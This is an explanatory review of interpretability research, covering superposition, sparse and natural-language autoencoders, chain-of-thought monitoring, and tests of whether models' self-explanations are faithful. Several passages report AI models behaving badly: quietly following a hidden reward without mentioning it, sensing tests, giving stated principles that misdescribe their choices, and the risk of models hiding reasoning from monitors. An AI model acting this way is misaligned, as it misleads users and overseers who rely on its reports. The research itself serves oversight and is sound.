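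Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that the test score did not reflect. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been building the rotation algorithm gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

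### More features than neurons

The addition network performs one task, every input has a known right answer, and people had worked out the mathematics long before. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing the network took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models have more and bigger circuits and perform harder tasks.

Olah and colleagues had already met a more basic obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate it most strongly contain whiskers or shiny car fronts, not a blend of the two, so the neuron is not detecting something they have in common. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggested that networks spread each feature over many neurons to fit in more features than they have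 neurons, and called this superposition.

For example, two neurons can represent three features. Suppose feature A is represented by the activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. A later layer can measure how much of a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number for that feature and adding the results. If only A is present, the measurements are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so ignoring negative values leaves only A, at full strength. If A and B are both present, each measures 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), which is the same result as when no feature is present.

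Superposition therefore works when few features are present at a time, which is usually the case in the world. Most photographs, for example, contain neither a cat nor a car. But superposition makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the second neuron is positive for B and negative for C, and the first is involved in all three. Hinton's point that a feature's meaning depends on its interactions with others is true of these neurons, but less true of the directions A, B and C, if researchers can find them.

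### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations recorded from the first. It has a dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than there are neurons, and it rebuilds each set of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each strength fᵢ is zero or positive. A layer of ordinary weights calculates the strengths from h. Training adjusts these weights and the dictionary together to minimise

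loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many directions at once, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. The penalty favours directions that each contribute a lot to the reconstruction when they are used and are absent the rest of the time, whereas without it the autoencoder could copy the activations using an arbitrary mix of directions.

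The result is a list of numbered features with no names. To name one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. The name is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by strengthening or removing the feature and checking how the output changes.

The method finds the true features only if its assumptions hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are directions and that few are active at once. The penalty can also distort which features the method finds. In the example above, A and B together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87), which have length 1. A dictionary with separate entries for A and B needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild them exactly. One with an extra entry for "A and B together" needs a strength of only 1, so its penalty is half as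 large. If A and B often occur together, training may add the combined entry even though the network never treats the pair as a single thing. A low loss is evidence that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but the network might divide them up differently.

### Patching and attribution graphs

A list of features shows what a network may represent, but researchers also need to know which features affect a particular answer. They test this with activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and copy an activation from one run into the other.

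For example, we can run the counting network with both inputs on, but replace the value of its "both" unit with the value from a run with one input on. The output changes from 0 to 1, just as it did when we forced that unit off. Patching the "at least one" unit instead changes nothing, because that unit was on in both runs. The "both" unit therefore accounts for the difference between these two cases. But if we compare one input on with no inputs on, only patching the "at least one" unit changes the output. The results depend on the pair of inputs, so researchers have to choose a pair that suits their question.

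Patching every feature separately would take too long in a large model, so researchers use attribution graphs to estimate many of the effects at once, usually with a substitute model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process it. To build the substitute, researchers train a sparse replacement for each block that takes the same input and gives nearly the same output, but uses a few active features in place of thousands of overlapping neurons. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention pattern and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. With the attention pattern and corrections fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. Software can then draw a graph from the words of the prompt, through the features,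 to the answer, and leave out the weakest links.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses an attribution graph to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, where the research was done. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the question, before it used the tool. Its final answer drew more strongly on this early result than on the tool's output.

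The graph gives a specific account of what caused a puzzling answer. But it describes a simplified version of the model with a fixed attention pattern, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one number more than another. To test the account, researchers still have to change the features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

### Descriptions of activations in words

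Reading features and graphs takes training and time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore introduced the natural language autoencoder, whose output is ordinary English. Like a sparse autoencoder, it aims to compress activations and rebuild them, but it uses a written description instead of a list of features.

The method uses two more copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and predicts the original activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions and teaches the reconstructor to predict more accurately from those descriptions.

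An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise passages of text, telling it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries before the main training. This affects the style and content of the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

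They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. So a few hundred words can recover most of the variation in thousands of numbers, but 20 to 40 percent of it remains unexplained.

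To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description from the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activations at that point. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

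The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). In a more precise test, the researchers replaced the activations completely with the reconstruction from the edited text, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The part of the activations that the description misses may matter, or the larger model may also store its plan elsewhere.

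A push towards "mouse" might also work simply by making that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number, but the instructions at the top of the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the formula and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. The edit involved no numbers, so it must have worked through something about the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

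### What a good reconstruction proves

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of the couplet, reproduced in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), wrongly stated that the text included the words "Wearing my white jacket". A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the original texts and found that the descriptions were right about the general theme more often than about specific details. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose.

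Nothing in the training rewards true descriptions. A verbalizer could write "mouse" whenever the activations encode a rabbit and "rabbit" whenever they encode a mouse, and the reconstructor could reverse the swap. Their reconstructions would be exactly as good as those of a pair that used the words correctly, but every description of a rabbit would be false. A high score therefore proves that the text carries information about the activations to this particular reconstructor, but not that the reconstructor interprets the text as we do.

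In early experiments, when the researchers skipped the training on summaries, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text, close to a private code, even as reconstruction improved. They tested the final version for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But these checks would not catch the exchange of rabbits and mice, which would survive translation. The rhyme experiment would catch it, because changing the text to "mouse" made the model write about mice, and if the words had been exchanged it would have written about rabbits. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the descriptions than the reconstruction scores are.

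Even when the words have their normal meanings, a false sentence can remain in a description because the reconstructor doesn't use it, or because it is useful. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

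Anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but the most important claims are about the model itself and can't be checked that way. In safety tests, for example, descriptions sometimes stated that the model suspected a test when it had written nothing to suggest this. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on them. The verbalizer might be reading a suspicion in the activations, or it might detect only that the text looks like a test and add the suspicion itself. A reconstructor could decode the description equally well in either case.

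The researchers tried to separate these possibilities indirectly. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the signs of suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the signs increased or decreased accordingly. The second result is more convincing because it came from changing the model's internal state directly. It shows that the descriptions respond to something in that state, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly the model believes anything.

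They also say that the verbalizer is itself "fundamentally a black box" and that its descriptions cannot reveal which algorithm a model uses. These descriptions do not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation because they give no chain of causes. They are more like LIME's explanations, which are most useful for raising suspicions that someone can then check.

The descriptions have led to discoveries when used in that way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian, as though the user's first language were Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. In another test, automated investigators had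 to uncover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, they succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

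## The view that a language model can explain itself

Language models reopened the question of whether deep learning can explain its own decisions, mainly because some of the text they write is part of how they reach an answer. Asking a model for its reasons takes much less work than reading its activations, but the reply may not reflect how the model reached its answer, because a model trained on human writing has learned what good reasons sound like.

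### Text as part of the calculation

A language model writes one token at a time. It runs the text so far through all its layers to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats, so it computes later tokens from earlier ones. If it writes "17 × 6 = 102" while working out 17 × 6 + 5, it can then add 5 to the written 102. Researchers call reasoning text that comes before the answer a chain of thought.

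*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Hinton endorsed, argues that a model cannot solve hard enough problems without writing out intermediate steps. Inside the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when attention carries it from one word to the next. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. Suppose a network has 80 layers, and each can perform one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Without writing anything, the network can complete at most 80 steps. To solve a problem with 200 steps, it has to write down some intermediate results, as most people do for long division.

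A self-explanation written after the answer cannot have contributed to it. If a user asks why a model chose B, the model starts from the question, the letter B and the request for reasons, and another model given the same text could write an equally convincing reply. But attention also lets the model use activations from when it read the question and chose B, so the cause of the answer could influence the explanation, though only experiments can show whether it does.

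### Monitoring the chain of thought

Korbak and colleagues are most interested in reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training mostly rewards the final answer and does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning text. The text may therefore include things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues recommend research into monitors, automated systems that read the text and flag anything suspicious for developers to block or review. They report that models exploiting flaws in their training, or obeying instructions planted on a website, often write in their reasoning that they are doing so.

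A monitor can work because a model needs to write down its reasoning on some tasks and tends to do so on others. The tendency gives little assurance, since a model could lose or override it, and Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on it. They accept that even when a model needs to write down its reasoning, it could give words private meanings or write down only the harmless part. They think people can usually read current chains of thought because models learn from ordinary human language before they learn to reason at length.

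That could change with the way developers build and train models. Korbak and colleagues list several risks:

- Much more training that rewards only correct results could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Training the reasoning text itself to be short or inoffensive could make it less faithful.
- Training final answers to please people could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.
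- New designs could let models reason at length in their activations without writing anything.

They ask developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. They make no recommendation about showing the text to users, because developers embarrassed by some passages could train the reasoning to look harmless. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive measures of the text's legibility and coverage, which any capable language model can apply with the right prompt.

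The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is about safety more than explanation. A monitor succeeds if the text contains enough signs of serious misbehaviour, even if it omits much of what led to the answer. A rejected loan applicant, however, wants the reason for one decision. A model may be able to make that decision in a single pass through its layers, in which case the reason need not appear in the text.

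### Testing explanations by prediction

The best evidence about the explanations that models give users comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. The paper assumes that a faithful explanation should help. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but would not do so in a patient who differs only in age, its explanation should mention age.

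They tested 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets describe people, such as patients, employees or bank customers. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a car must hit one group or another. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
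2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

In the six datasets about people, the new question differed from the original in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues took it from another real record so that it would describe a plausible person. They used five predictors, averaged their accuracy, and calculated:

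gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A gain of 0 means they made no difference, and a negative gain means the predictors did better without them.

All 18 models showed a gain, ranging from 11% to 37%, with the highest for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of 35%. Larger models gave more helpful explanations, but only up to a modest size. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

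These figures depend partly on who is predicting. The two best predictors were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations. Explanations improved their accuracy by only about five percentage points, removing roughly a quarter of their errors, while weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points. A skilled reader may therefore learn less from an explanation than the headline figures suggest.

The gain also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from one Gemma model made predictions much worse, with a gain of −30%. Some failures were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that knew the usual answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B would have achieved a gain of 78%, while the model's explanations gave a gain of 36%.

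In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is too harsh for some of them, because the count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway. But it fits an explanation GPT-5.2 gave for its choice in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The stated principle predicts the wrong answer to the second dilemma, whereas "spare the women" predicts both answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

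This was not typical of the failures. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, changes in education and occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant information and were not hiding prejudice.

### Comparison with other models' explanations

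To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the three best models in each family, with the last column calculated from unrounded figures.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference (percentage points) |
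|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay, junior position, age and education. The new question described someone with more education and longer service, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors guessed the model's answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

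The advantage is consistent but small. The substitute explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, even though they explained a different model's decision. Most of what the predictors learned must therefore have applied to both models, such as which features any sensible judge would consider.

The advantage could also come from a reasoning model rereading its own chain of thought before it explains itself, rather than from insight into its activations. However, the Gemma models, which do not reason this way, also had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their main results combine explanations that could have influenced the answer with explanations that could not. They also gave predictors the raw chains of thought from the Qwen models. These were less helpful than the explanations, perhaps because the chains were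 about five times as long and the predictors had to find the relevant parts.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can learn things about itself that an outsider can't. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by asking models how they would behave in hypothetical situations. For example, they might ask a model for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

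At first the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new sets of questions. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in overall ability cannot explain the result. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although that training included no questions about the model itself.

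*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for results like these. Differences in two models' training data or built-in tendencies could be enough to make one of them better at predicting itself. If a model only guessed what anyone would write after "Mount", its guess would still reflect its own tendencies, and so would fit its own behaviour best.

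Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own reply and then read the letter from it. Even if they do, a model could work out that it would write "Fuji" without knowing why it preferred "Fuji" to "Everest". The advantage disappeared on a question closer to reasons, which was whether pressure from a user, such as "Are you sure?", would change Llama's answer. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

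### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves poorly, training might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to produce correct explanations, which they used as training data. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without it. They then trained a copy of the model to say whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

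The trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right explanation 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen without it. The untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened in about half. Training also helped with predicting the results of activation patching, where the scores were 64.0% for the trained Qwen, 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for the untrained Qwen.

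Results on another task suggest that this advantage comes from similarity between the explaining model and the model it explains. The task was to describe which inputs activate a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and an older relative, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, so a close relative may be able to explain a model as well as the model itself can. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the small model's activations into close equivalents of its own. Li and colleagues also conclude that explanations are better when the two models' activations are more alike.

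Training creates a further problem, because it changes the model. A model that learns to explain its former self may be wrong about its present behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this by training models to minimise:

loss = error in explanations + λ × drift in ordinary answers

The correct explanations always described the original model. The drift term, weighted by λ, penalised the new model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original, but some differences remained. Where the two models' correct explanations differed, the new model gave the one that was true of itself 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the drift term, its explanations fitted the original model better.

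The training examples could even come from a different model. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model, its explanations still fit Qwen better than Llama, even though the correct explanations for the two models agreed only 53% of the time. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, they taught a model answers to nonsense questions without explanations of them. The model was then 90.5% accurate at explaining how hints affected those answers.

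To find out why this worked, Guo and colleagues patched activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the drift term. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing introspection, meaning an accurate self-report caused by the internal state it describes. The correlation shows that the answer and the explanation depend on many of the same activations, but it does not prove that they share one mechanism.

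The task was also much easier than explaining a decision from scratch, because the question named the cue. The model had to predict what would happen without the cue, but it did not have to find the cause itself. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and they do not know whether broader training would work as well.

### Reports that follow the wording

Suggestions in a model's instructions can also change what it says about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every action, the models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that supposedly reset their internal state and relieved strain but did nothing. After models used the tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although they had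 made no progress on the task.

Szeider compared this with a neutral tool for checking the system's status, which had a smaller effect. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1 but was clear for the other three models. Further tests showed that the effect came mainly from the tool's description. When the instructions told models to disregard such language, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported relief, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

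Szeider's test, semantic invariance, requires a report to stay the same when the wording changes but the situation does not. Szeider suggests that the models that failed may have written what the description led a reader to expect. Alternatively, the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the reports may have been accurate. Under either interpretation, the ratings are weak evidence of progress on the task. The experiment tested reports of states rather than reasons for decisions, so its results are compatible with the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. But they are a reason to test whether stated reasons also change with irrelevant wording.

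### An objection to the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests alter or remove the words an explanation identifies as important and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may give a different answer simply because someone reran it or deleted a comma. It may also answer from general knowledge when the relevant words are missing. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that those words mattered.

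The prediction test avoids some of these problems. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of damaged text and estimated how much of the error came from inconsistent answers. When they reworded the instructions for one model, the gains were similar, ranging from 26% to 30%. They have not tested free-form answers, where it is harder to define a correct prediction.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. This is too strong as a general claim, since attention gives a model access to its earlier activations, and the patching experiment suggests that training can teach it to use them. Their practical proposal, to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, does not depend on this claim. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision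 to a doctor, who can check that evidence without knowing what caused the model's answer. This works for questions about the patient, but someone who wants to know whether the model is biased still needs a faithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### Prediction without the cause

The explanation "the inputs match, so the answer is 0" predicts every output of the network that counts its active inputs, but it doesn't name the cause. A language model's explanation of itself could also predict its outputs without naming their cause. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's age, but its explanation cites cholesterol. If older patients in the records usually have higher cholesterol, the explanation will lead to many correct predictions of the model's diagnoses. A pair of patients who differ only in age would reveal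 the mistake, but the explanation could still improve predictions on average. To find the cause, researchers have to change age while keeping cholesterol fixed, or plant a hint that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

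## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Changing an input or planting a hint can show that an explanation is false, but several explanations may pass every test researchers think of. If those explanations conflict, it is unclear what any of them describes.

Hinton argues that retraining a network produces different features. This shows at most that two networks can do the same job in different ways, and each could still have exactly one correct explanation. Rival explanations of a single network are a bigger problem for anyone explaining a decision, because the decision came from one network whose weights were already fixed.

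### Features that recur across networks

The universality hypothesis is Olah and colleagues' claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites studies going back to 2015 in which networks with different starting weights often developed similar features. A stronger version from 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this is meant to apply even to networks that handle different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

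However, measures of similarity between networks can be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, using an index on which 1 means two models represent inputs in the same way. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models, whose weights are random, scored 0.864. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a high score can come from their shared design. The trained models were similar mostly in the layers that process the input, and much less similar in how they got from the input to an answer.

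Modular addition allows a more direct test, because researchers can work out which algorithm a network has learned. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on this task, like the one Nanda and colleagues analysed, arranged the numbers in a circle. But one of the seven, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also found many networks that didn't. It reports that only 34% of its one-layer transformers met a strict test for circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

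### Two ways to add on a circle

Even networks that use circles can add in different ways. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and added by rotation, a method they call the Clock. They fixed the other's attention so that it could not vary with the input, and that network learned a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, these four sums all have the answer 4:

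| Sum | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 7 + 9 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 + 11 | none | 0 |

The halfway points all lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each of the other answers has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by identifying which line the point is on. This fails for 5 + 11 because 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which is on every line.

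The scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer c differ by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59 for a circle with frequency k, and the extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. If a network uses the Pizza method, its score for the right answer should therefore fall as the two numbers get closer to opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention but not in the other one. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Clock network got every sum right with three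 circles.

A network's design helps determine which method it learns. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Some networks near the boundary may have used both.

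Other researchers deny that these are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons in hundreds of circuits and concluded that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes what Pizza and Clock networks might have in common. In both kinds of network, when the task is addition modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers about four away, since 59/15 is 3.93. Neurons with this frequency together narrow the answer to numbers spaced roughly four apart. Groups with other frequencies narrow it to numbers with different spacings, and only the right answer fits every group.

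Both descriptions can be true. Researchers can use the common one to know what to expect from a new network trained on this task. They need the finer one to predict that a network reduced to a single circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers if it uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock.

Language models that perform equally well can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so that the next name should be "Mary". The researchers replaced the outputs of some attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) with outputs from a run on another sentence, and looked for the smallest set of heads that switched the model to that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. The set had three heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and two in each of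 five other models with the same architecture, although all six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. When the threshold was raised to 95%, some of the five needed three heads and others two, even though they differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices.

Hinton was therefore right that retraining can change how a network works, although some features recur. This variation limits how far an explanation of one network applies to another. But Zhong and colleagues could still tell which method each of their networks used, so the variation is no reason to think that a particular network cannot be explained.

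### Thousands of accounts of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". It was small enough for them to list the possible explanations instead of searching for one good one. They used two methods that researchers also apply to larger networks.

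One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed "exclusive or" perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

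A neuron can match more than one logic gate, depending on which activations we count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as 1, and AND if we count only activations above 0.7.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. "Exclusive or" has several algorithms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 and tested two on this network. They looked for neurons that matched each intermediate step and used activation patching to check whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. In total, 159 ways of matching neurons to steps passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

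These numbers overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. If a network has two routes to an answer, each can be enough by itself. Two different algorithms that both pass the intervention test are harder to reconcile.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Language models perform many tasks,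 so results from tiny networks trained on one task may not apply to them.

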